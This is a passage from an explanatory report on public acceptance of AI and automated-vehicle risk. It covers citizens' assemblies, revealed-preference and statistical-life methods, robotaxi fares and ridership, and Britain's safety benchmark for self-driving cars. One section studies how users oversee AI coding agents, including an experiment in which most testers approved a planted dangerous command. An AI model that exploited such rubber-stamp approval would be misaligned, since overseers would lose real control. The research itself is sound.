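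The ICO also acknowledges that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how reliably the systems would work in practice. Some experts dispute that the trade-off exists, because simple models that people can understand are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. The votes show what jurors would give up if they had to choose, but regulators should first check whether that choice is necessary for a real system.

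The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, used the juries' findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context and a decision's effects on people. Van der Veer and colleagues similarly argue against a single rule on explanations for every field.

### What other AI assemblies have asked for

The RSA's jury met for four days between May and October 2018, with 25 to 29 people attending. It considered the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" DeepMind, Google's AI company, funded the jury. After hearing from 24 experts, jurors asked for unbiased training data, independent audits, and human oversight in proportion to the importance of the decision. They also wanted organisations to be held accountable, for example through a legal requirement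 to explain decisions and a right to appeal.

Jurors' trust in the organisation using the system affected their views. They broadly supported AI in the NHS but were much more worried about facial recognition by the police, whom some distrusted. The RSA planned to bring the jurors back in the autumn to hear how companies and public bodies responded. But no public body had commissioned the jury, so none had promised to act on its conclusions.

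Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller, with 12 members. The Sortition Foundation, which organises selection by lot, recruited them to attend the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They were asked to give a verdict on AI and make recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), an announcement by HVM, the company that ran the discussions. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) reports that the panel ended the week with seven recommendations on how to develop and introduce AI. Because the panel was addressing four audiences, no single institution was clearly responsible for responding.

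The Belgian panel had a much broader task. Its 60 members discussed AI's risks and opportunities, how it should develop in Europe, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and called for AI education, global agreements and less concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted people involved throughout important decisions that use AI, such as medical diagnoses and loans, instead of only approving the result.

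The panel wanted different oversight in different fields. In medicine, it wanted a human to make the final decision because people can be held accountable. In defence, members could accept a machine's decision if people had checked the data it used and remained responsible for the outcome.

European officials welcomed the panel's work but made no clear commitments. Hendrik Van de Velde, who coordinated the Belgian presidency, said society must be heard on AI, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the beEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying "we should ensure we leave no one behind".

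The Swiss assembly also considered AI's broader effects on society. It called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Members opposed letting AI make decisions for them and wanted limits on how much AI can decide alone. The organisers presented the proposals as a basis for further political discussion, so the government had no obligation to respond.

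The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly", rather than a citizens' assembly, held in Scotland in the spring of 2026. The 99 participants came from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and discussed how Britain and Scotland should build, fund and govern AI. Their main recommendation was that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. They also wanted the law to require that private companies' use of NHS Scotland data benefit the public. The university's announcement does not mention a response from either government.

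### Conditions instead of failure rates

All four groups set conditions, but no limit on failure rates appears in the RSA jury's conditions, the Belgian panel's nine messages, the Swiss proposals or the University of Edinburgh's summary of the Scottish event. The RSA, Belgian and Swiss groups wanted human involvement or limits on what AI can decide alone. The RSA jury also supported a right of appeal, and the Scottish participants wanted the public-benefit test.

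None of these groups had to set a numerical limit, so their results don't show that ordinary people are unable or unwilling to set one. The Belgian organisers asked for a broad vision and avoided technical details that might soon be out of date. The Manchester and Coventry juries considered figures because their organisers gave them some, but they chose between three systems and did not set a maximum error rate.

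Conditions can also hide disagreements that a number would reveal. The Belgian panel wanted people to be able to explain medical decisions that use AI, or intervene in them, whereas most British jurors chose a system for diagnosing strokes that gave no explanations. The two groups may not disagree, because the Belgians never had to decide how many correct diagnoses they would give up for an explanation, and the British jurors still expected doctors to talk to patients.

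### Small groups and self-selection

The two British juries show how much small groups can differ. They heard the same presentations and had the same facilitators, and they voted similarly in three of the four cases. For recruitment, however, Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. A regulator who held only the Coventry jury would have seen a clear preference that the Manchester jury did not share.

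The RSA replies that assemblies serve a different purpose from surveys, because they help people with different views learn about an issue and reach considered conclusions. Like focus groups, assemblies can uncover the reasons for people's views and suggest safeguards, but they can't show how common a view is. Repeating a jury in several places can show which conclusions depend on who happened to attend.

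The people who accept an invitation may also be unusual. The Swiss organisers measured this by comparing the people who answered their initial survey, those who were willing and able to attend, and those who took part.

| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing and available (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

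The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the people surveyed. The second draw overcorrected the difference in education and reduced the political one. But only about a tenth of the 7,000 people invited had answered the survey. The EPFL AI Center suggests that the technical topic discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. As in Meta's deliberative poll, balancing the group by education can't fully correct for this.

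Recruiting jurors through adverts can produce an unrepresentative jury. Of the 36 British jurors, 32 came through a job website, so they may have had more experience of applying for jobs than most people. This could have made explanations seem more important to them in the recruitment case.

Even a representative group may contain few of the people a system affects most. The RSA held two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities because it expected a general jury to drown out their experiences.

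### Control of the agenda and the experts

Organisers can influence an assembly through its question, witnesses and facilitators. Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that it mainly lent support to existing EU policy. "Citizenwashing" means using public participation to make a policy look more democratic than it is.

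Petit and Oleart argue that the panel's questions took AI's development for granted, so members could discuss how it should develop but not whether it should. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consulting and business, and critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. Petit and Oleart also saw a moderator cut off a member who asked why a discussion of AI in warfare had left out Israel.

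Their most serious finding is that the organisers changed the experts for the final weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Learning about AI may have reassured them, but so may the choice of experts, and surveys at only the start and end can't distinguish the two.

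The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU emphasises that members chose their own themes and that experts responded to the points they raised. An oversight committee also followed the process. Some of the final text is unfavourable to technology companies. It criticises monopolies, suggests a tax on robots, and says that Europe must be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules. Petit and Oleart attended the joint sessions but could follow only the French-speaking small groups. Their evidence shows that the organisers influenced what members heard, but it doesn't show that the organisers determined the conclusions.

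A similar concern applies to the Swiss assembly, which the EPFL AI Center organised. One of the center's professors gave the introductory talk, and the assembly then recommended lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members may well have made this recommendation anyway, since 57% of people in the initial survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but high ratings are weak evidence of balance because people can't easily judge whether a speaker left out an important argument.

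The British juries had stronger protections. Three independent reviewers checked the materials for bias, the organisers published the materials, and separate researchers collected and analysed the jurors' reasons. Even so, the witnesses differed between the health cases and the others. Organisers can reduce the risk that the choice of witnesses sways jurors by letting critics and supporters of a system each choose some of the witnesses, and by including people affected by the system's mistakes.

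### Cost and the risk of being ignored

Assemblies take a lot of time and money for the number of people they reach. The British juries used 180 days of jurors' time, and payments to jurors came to £18,900. Organisers must also pay for staff and venues, and sometimes for hotels and interpreters. This may be reasonable for a rule that will affect millions of people, but a regulator couldn't convene an assembly every time a company updates its software.

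The expense is harder to justify if nobody acts on the results. The EU's institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel first met. The panel aimed to inspire the EU's wider strategy for 2024 to 2029, which leaders adopted about a month after the panel presented its report. Its members seem to have anticipated that their work might be ignored, because they asked decision-makers to follow up on it.

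In an interview for Wetherall-Grujić's *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (2024), Maarten Demarsin, one of the panel's organisers, said that it was not supposed to replace legislators. This answers critics who fear that assemblies take power from elected representatives. Even if a panel's advice is non-binding, an institution could promise in advance to accept or reject each recommendation by a certain date and give its reasons.

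The British juries may have had more influence because they had a narrow question and a regulator, the ICO, helped to commission them for guidance it was already preparing. The RSA warns that ignoring an assembly's conclusions could damage public trust, so an institution with no decision to make may do better to wait until it has one.

### Dividing the work between assemblies and experts

Assemblies are better suited to setting values than to investigating technical failures. If a bank's AI agent sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, engineers have to find the fault within hours, and they may need confidential records or details of a security flaw that criminals could exploit. An assembly would be too slow and would lack the expertise, and sharing the information with its members could create new risks.

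Before the failure, members of the public could consider what risks are worth taking for faster payments, who should bear the losses, and when a human must approve a transaction. They could also help set limits on emergency powers, so that officials could act quickly within them. For example, an assembly might recommend that officials be allowed to suspend the agent for two days without consultation, but not to read customers' messages.

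*Deliberating the algorithmic future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes a similar case, in which a jury of Brussels residents discussed a hypothetical AI system for allocating electricity during a shortage. Engineers operate the grid during one, but whether hospitals, homes or businesses should keep their power is partly a question of values, which people can discuss long beforehand.

After an incident, an assembly could review whether the company and the regulator had kept to the agreed limits. It would first need a reliable technical account of the incident, preferably from investigators who work for neither, so that the institutions under review don't control the evidence.

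Jonathan Moskovic, a member of the Belgian panel's oversight committee, told Wetherall-Grujić that "nothing is too complex for citizens to have a say on". Citizens can have that say and still leave the diagnosis to experts, because they can judge whether a risk is worth taking without being able to find a software fault. But experts' technical choices can affect judgements about values. In the British juries, someone had to decide what counted as an accurate shortlist and which three systems to offer. An assembly that sets limits on risk therefore needs to be able to question how experts define an error, and to ask for options they have left out.

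## What people's behaviour shows about the risks they accept

People's behaviour can serve as a check on what they say in surveys and juries, where they lose nothing by accepting too much risk. Passengers who get into a driverless taxi could lose something, as could programmers who let an AI agent run commands on their computers.

### Starr's argument from history

Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms through trial, error and correction. If a machine kills too many people, the public stops using it or demands changes, until the remaining risk is one it will bear. Accident statistics would then show which risks society accepts, and a regulator could judge a new technology by the risks of older ones with similar benefits. Liu and colleagues point out that this reasoning implies self-driving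 cars are acceptable once they are as safe as human drivers, although people in surveys wanted them to be four to five times as safe.

Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their monetary benefits. He found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

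Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with his own data but found different relationships between risk and benefit. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so people would accept only about 3.5 times the risk for double the benefit. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, so they would accept about 64 times the risk. The two fitted curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000.

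Starr based his curve for involuntary risks on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He estimated no benefit for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 with another reasonable method. With so few points, moving one can change the whole curve.

Starr also found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, because miners would earn something even in a safe job, and found that the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger. Wages also depended on other things, since larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones despite having lower accident rates.

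A more basic objection is that people may bear risks they never knew about, never chose or could not avoid. Tenants have not accepted the danger of a leaking boiler if they don't know about it, and have not freely chosen it if they can't afford to move. People also decide according to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk in accident records. Otway and Cohen add that people take risks for reasons such as prestige, and that past preferences may not last when technology is changing society quickly. This last point matters for AI agents because there has been little time for trial, error and correction.

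### How economists put a price on a small risk

Economists use a narrower version of Starr's method. They study individual choices in which people trade money against danger, rather than what society as a whole has come to accept.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Among 10,000 people who take the riskier job, one more will die each year on average, and together they will earn an extra $14.2 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life:

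Value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million

The same calculation works for purchases. Someone willing to pay up to $142 for a safety device that lowers their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is trading money for safety at the same rate. The $14.2 million figure describes how people trade money against very small risks, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die. It would probably be much higher if the risk were large.

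Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists compare workers with similar education, experience and occupations, and estimate how much of the remaining difference in pay is associated with the risk of death. If they leave out something important, such as the size of the firm, they can mistake its effect on pay for the effect of danger.

The workers also need to know the risks. A 1977 article on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that people can reach any level of injury risk they want by choosing their activities and goods, but it assumes that they assess the risks accurately. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that poor information cripples markets for risk, and that people overreact to some dangers and virtually ignore others.

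Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The method dates from the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which set the value at $9.1 million for 2012. Inflation and rising real incomes account for the increase.

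### What a safer five-mile ride is worth

This value makes it possible to check whether people who pay extra for a robotaxi are paying for safety. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, an announcement from the American road safety agency, estimates that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled in 2025. For a trip of five miles:

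- **Risk of a death:** 5 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000055, or about 1 in 18 million
- **Value of removing it:** 0.000000055 × $14,200,000 = $0.78

A car that never killed anyone would therefore be worth about 78 cents more per trip than an average one. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a lower death rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which lowers the value to 70 cents. The value to the passenger alone is smaller still, because the death rate also counts pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

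Robotaxi fares have exceeded human drivers' fares by much more than that. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected fares in the San Francisco area in two periods. EVMagz reported the first set and Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* the second. The last column shows the implied value of a statistical life if passengers paid the whole difference to avoid the risk of death on a five-mile trip.

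| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Waymo's premium over Uber | Implied value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 | $4.85 | $88 million |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 | $2.22 | $40 million |

These values are about three and six times the official value. The premium over Uber also fell by more than half in about eight months, and people's concern for their own safety is unlikely to have fallen that fast. Passengers must have been paying largely for something else. Obi's chief revenue officer suggested excitement about the technology and its novelty.

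The calculation leaves out injuries, which are far more common than deaths, so safety could still account for part of the premium. But the fares alone can't show how much. The fares are also only what companies offered, and Obi's figures don't show who accepted them.

Low fares are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Tesla was probably subsidising its rides to gain customers, while still paying safety monitors to sit in the cars. A passenger who chose Tesla may have wanted to save money and not minded waiting, so the choice doesn't show that they accepted a greater risk in return for a discount.

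A company whose app offers both driverless and human-driven cars could learn more by randomly varying the fares, waiting times and safety information that customers see. It could then estimate how much weight customers give to each, using the same kind of model that researchers use for choice experiments. The choices would be real, but the company would have to persuade customers that the safety figures were true.

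### Ridership after bad publicity

Robotaxi use has grown quickly. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was its busiest month there, with 50% more rides than in September 2025.

The record followed a summer of bad news about Waymo. In early June, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation into close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. Two weeks later, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covered a recall and a passenger whose car had driven through the cones of a construction zone and sped up while a police officer pursued it. In July, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026)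 described complaints that the cars had worsened holiday traffic jams and that vandals had endangered a passenger.

| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| June | About 315,000 |
| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

Hubbard notes that the dip in rides coincides with a period when Waymo stopped using freeways. The pause lasted more than two months, and Waymo brought freeways back gradually from the end of July. A trip that avoids freeways can take much longer, so some passengers may have left because the service was slower. The dip is therefore not clear evidence that the news scared passengers away and that they soon forgot it.

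Growing supply also makes the recovery harder to interpret, because ridership can rise when more people can get a car, even if no one has become more willing to ride. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing the total to 14 cities. In California the fleet kept growing over the summer, and the share of miles that the cars drove without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter. This could mean that demand was weak, but Hubbard also suggests that Waymo was moving cars into new areas or using them less efficiently after the freeway pause.

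No published study appears to isolate the effect of a widely reported crash on demand. Researchers could compare bookings just before and after the news, among customers who saw the same fares and waiting times, and check whether demand fell more in the city where the crash happened than elsewhere. The ridership figures show that months of bad publicity did not cause a lasting collapse in demand, but they can't show whether it reduced Waymo's rides by 2% or 20%.

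*Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that some passengers sleep so soundly that it leads to emergency calls. This suggests that they aren't very worried about the driving, but someone going home late at night may simply be tired, and people who are afraid of the cars don't ride in them.

### Attitudes before and after a first ride

Riding in a driverless car might reassure people who were nervous about it. The closest evidence seems to be a 2025 survey by Obi. In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* reports that 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft.

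That figure doesn't show that riding changed anyone's mind. People who try a robotaxi probably liked the idea already, and Obi did not report what the same people had thought before their first ride. A proper test would survey people first, offer free rides to a random half of them, and survey everyone again. Tens of thousands of people joined Waymo's waiting lists in the three new cities, and the company is admitting them gradually. If it admitted them in random order, researchers could also compare those who had ridden with those still waiting, though the results would only apply to people keen enough to sign up.

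National attitudes have moved in the opposite direction from ridership. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* reports yearly surveys of about 2,000 American drivers. Respondents first watched a video about the levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains in charge. At Level 4, it drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5, it drives itself anywhere at any time.

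Drivers' trust in Level 2 rose between 2019 and 2025, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. They also became less comfortable with the idea of Level 5 technology in taxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with it in trains. In 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47.2% for a Level 2 car.

The foundation also had answers from 316 drivers at both the beginning and the end of the period. Of those who had first preferred Level 5, 57.1% later chose a lower level, and of those who had preferred no automation, 48.5% later chose a higher one. Some of this movement towards the middle would have happened even if preferences had not changed, because people who start at either end of a scale can move in only one direction, even if they answer carelessly.

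Ridership can grow while most of the country becomes more wary, because the two trends largely describe different people. In its record month, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in a state of some 39 million people, or one for every 770 residents. The surveys also ended in the summer of 2025, before much of the growth, and asked about taxis that can drive anywhere at any time, whereas passengers today use cars that operate only in certain areas. The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis' mistakes may have contributed to the distrust, but its surveys did not test this.

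### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents choose how much oversight to exercise each time they approve an action or let the agent continue alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines these choices in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. The study defines a turn as one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

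| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from checking each of the agent's steps in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits the survey by Kreps and colleagues, in which systems that could switch between human and machine control were as popular as those under full human control.

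Other explanations are possible. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so that mostly the more trusting users remained. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time. Some people may also have preferred automatic approval from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than danger. When Anthropic had its AI classify the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had already received enough help. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, which some users may have relied on. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it.

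Anthropic also studied individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Complex tasks are also not necessarily risky. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

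Most of the usage data come from programming, where users can test the result and often undo a mistake. A programmer who lets an agent edit files unsupervised may still want to approve every bank transfer. This is one reason the usage data do not contradict the people who told pollsters that an agent should ask before acting in high-stakes matters.

People can come to approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable. But an experiment suggests that people also stop reading the requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.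 Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval. Even so, the experiment shows why a regulator can't treat a click on "approve" as evidence that someone accepts a risk, since a person who hasn't read the command doesn't know what the risk is.

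Settings that users have to change themselves are better evidence. While the product still asked for approval by default, 25% of sessions began with all permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about commands. These users deliberately chose less oversight, although some may have been annoyed by the interruptions rather than confident in the agent.

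On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Future usage data will therefore reflect the company's choice as well as its users'. To learn what its customers prefer, a company could randomly assign new users to different defaults and count how many switch in each direction.

### People who have no choice to make

Ridership figures cover only people who ride. Pedestrians and other bystanders do not book or pay for a ride, so ridership cannot show what risk they would accept. A later section considers the separate question of whether they have consented.

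Non-users are also affected by problems other than crashes, such as disrupted emergency responses and the traffic on 4 July, which led San Francisco's mayor to contact the state government. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A passenger's decision to book a ride does not reflect these effects on other people.

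Non-users can still express their views through complaints, protests and votes, but this behaviour comes mostly from people with strong opinions. Someone who is mildly uneasy about the cars won't attend a public hearing, and someone who does attend may object to lost jobs rather than to the risk of a crash.

### Unknown risks and rare disasters

Users may not know what risks they are accepting. Before the reports in June, few passengers could have known that their car might speed through a construction zone. They had accepted that risk only in the sense that an accident table would record it. Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that crash rates also miss rides that go badly wrong without a collision. The attack by vandals is an example, and a passenger could not have learned about it from Waymo's crash record. Even the crash record takes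 some expertise to interpret. The experts in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) think it is improving, with caveats.

Behaviour is least informative about harms too rare to have happened yet. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Human drivers have about one fatal outcome for every 91 million miles, a rate that would produce an average of 0.37 deaths over the same distance (33.3 ÷ 91). If deaths occur independently, the probability of none is e^−0.37, or 69%. A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore probably complete the quarter without killing anyone, and its passengers would have no reason to change their habits.

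The same problem affects trust in AI agents. Suppose a programmer has used an agent for 750 sessions without a disaster. If the true rate were 1 disaster in 250 sessions, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 750. The programmer can therefore be fairly confident that disasters are rarer than that, but can't tell whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Users learn a lot from experience about an agent's everyday mistakes, and they are probably responding to this when they stop approving each action. They learn very little about whether the agent will one day delete a company's records, and Starr's process of trial and error can correct such a risk only after someone has been harmed.

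## Public research behind Britain's safety standard for automated vehicles

Regulators must decide which vehicles may drive themselves before they have much behaviour to study. Britain is setting a safety standard for that decision, and its government commissioned research on how the public understands the standard.

### How the standard got into law

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The transport secretary must consider the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and report each year on whether the vehicles in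 use perform in line with it.

The consultation on the draft statement, *Automated vehicles*, explains how the benchmark emerged. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, compared three possible standards for their January 2022 report:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
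- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. The Commissions recommended that the transport secretary set the standard. The government of the time then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. People choose whether to answer an open consultation, so these percentages do not measure public opinion.

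After Parliament wrote the benchmark into the Act, the government asked for evidence between 10 June and 1 September 2025 on what the benchmark should mean. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport also commissioned DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research to run workshops with members of the public. It published the workshop findings on 17 June 2026 with the draft statement, which was open for comment until 9 September.

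### The six workshops

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops with 84 people in Leicester (a large city), Stirling (a much smaller one) and rural Norfolk (around the village of Acle). Each area had one workshop for 15 drivers and another for 11 to 14 people who did not drive. Non-drivers were harder to recruit in Norfolk because some saw the journey to the venue in Norwich as a barrier. The separate workshops helped bring out the views of people who mostly encounter cars as pedestrians, cyclists or bus passengers.

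Three facilitators led the workshops. Participants talked about using the roads, watched a video about automated vehicles and questioned an expert. The organisers then introduced the benchmark and showed statistics on road deaths and serious injuries. Participants sorted cards describing driving scenarios, considered a trip to hospital in an automated vehicle, and ranked the kinds of evidence that would convince them it was safe. They completed online surveys before and after the workshops.

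| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The share who agreed that the benchmark could apply to both human drivers and automated vehicles also rose, from 55% to 89%. These changes are large, but the sample was small and not representative, and the study had no control group.

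### What "careful and competent" meant to participants

Participants described careful and competent driving mainly as a set of behaviours. Drivers and non-drivers both mentioned following the rules, anticipating hazards and being considerate. Drivers also emphasised being predictable and adaptable, while non-drivers emphasised staying calm and paying attention. Some rural drivers thought "careful" described a person's attitude and "competent" described their knowledge of the rules. They preferred "safe and competent" because they considered safety easier to measure.

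They disagreed much more about how high the standard was. In Stirling, one non-driver thought it should match the top 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers already met it. Most drivers in the workshops believed that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers at the Leicester workshop did.

Statistics on deaths and serious injuries mostly reinforced these opinions. People who already thought well of drivers found the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who thought badly of drivers found it high. A few people in Norfolk changed their minds, including one who connected the figures with frequent accidents on a local main road.

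Participants became more willing to accept the benchmark once they understood that it meant better than average. The organisers explained this with a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below that. According to the Department for Transport, the graph presented the benchmark as the "golden standard". The graph may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but it also gave participants an answer to a question the Act leaves open, which is what share of drivers are careful and competent.

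The research report and the draft statement also suggest different benchmarks. The report recommends criteria that make the benchmark equivalent to "only the standard of the very best drivers". The *Automated vehicles* consultation justifies an above-average benchmark more modestly, on the grounds that the average includes drivers who are careless, distracted or drunk. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

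By Philip Koopman's estimate for American drivers, leaving out the worst driving could still more than double the distance travelled per death. But a driver can be sober, attentive and obey the rules without being among the very best. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely, and it applies to every driver. Some participants may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the one in the draft.

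### Which failures people would accept

When participants considered a crash involving an automated vehicle, they rarely thought the circumstances excused it. They usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The organisers had already told them that the benchmark was high, which probably made them stricter.

Drivers in Leicester agreed that a vehicle could fail the standard by breaking rules, even if it reached its destination without incident. They said that on a good journey there were no near misses and the passenger felt comfortable. Some people expected automated vehicles to do better than any careful human, for example by obeying a road sign that was hidden from view. Rural participants wanted the vehicles to remain safe even if their software became corrupted or they lost their internet connection.

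Participants also objected to too much caution, such as braking suddenly, hesitating at roundabouts or overreacting to birds. Rural drivers worried that strict obedience to the rules would frustrate other drivers and provoke dangerous behaviour, and they wanted the vehicles to cross road markings when safety required it. Rural non-drivers wanted the vehicles to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the roads, very closely, but would allow them to break the law to avoid an accident.

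Participants had some tolerance for mistakes. One non-driver in Leicester said "we give human drivers a certain level of leniency" and thought automated vehicles deserved the same chance. Some rural drivers expected the vehicles to "make no mistakes", but acknowledged that nobody could remove all risk while humans were driving on the same roads.

The research examined which behaviours and measures mattered to people, not how many crashes they would tolerate, so it does not establish an acceptable failure rate. A participant who refused to excuse one crash might still have accepted a fleet that crashed half as often as human drivers, because judging a single crash is different from judging a rate.

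An earlier project by Reed Mobility looked for ethical limits on self-driving vehicles. It surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus service. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a charity that supports research on roads, reports broad support for several "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time or money. Such a rule could exclude some risks regardless of the crash rate, but the draft statement contains nothing as explicit.

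### What people wanted regulators to monitor

Participants consistently opposed letting companies assess their own vehicles. In the final survey, they chose the type of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe.

| Most trusted information | Participants |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Collisions, injuries and deaths in real use | 16 |
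| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
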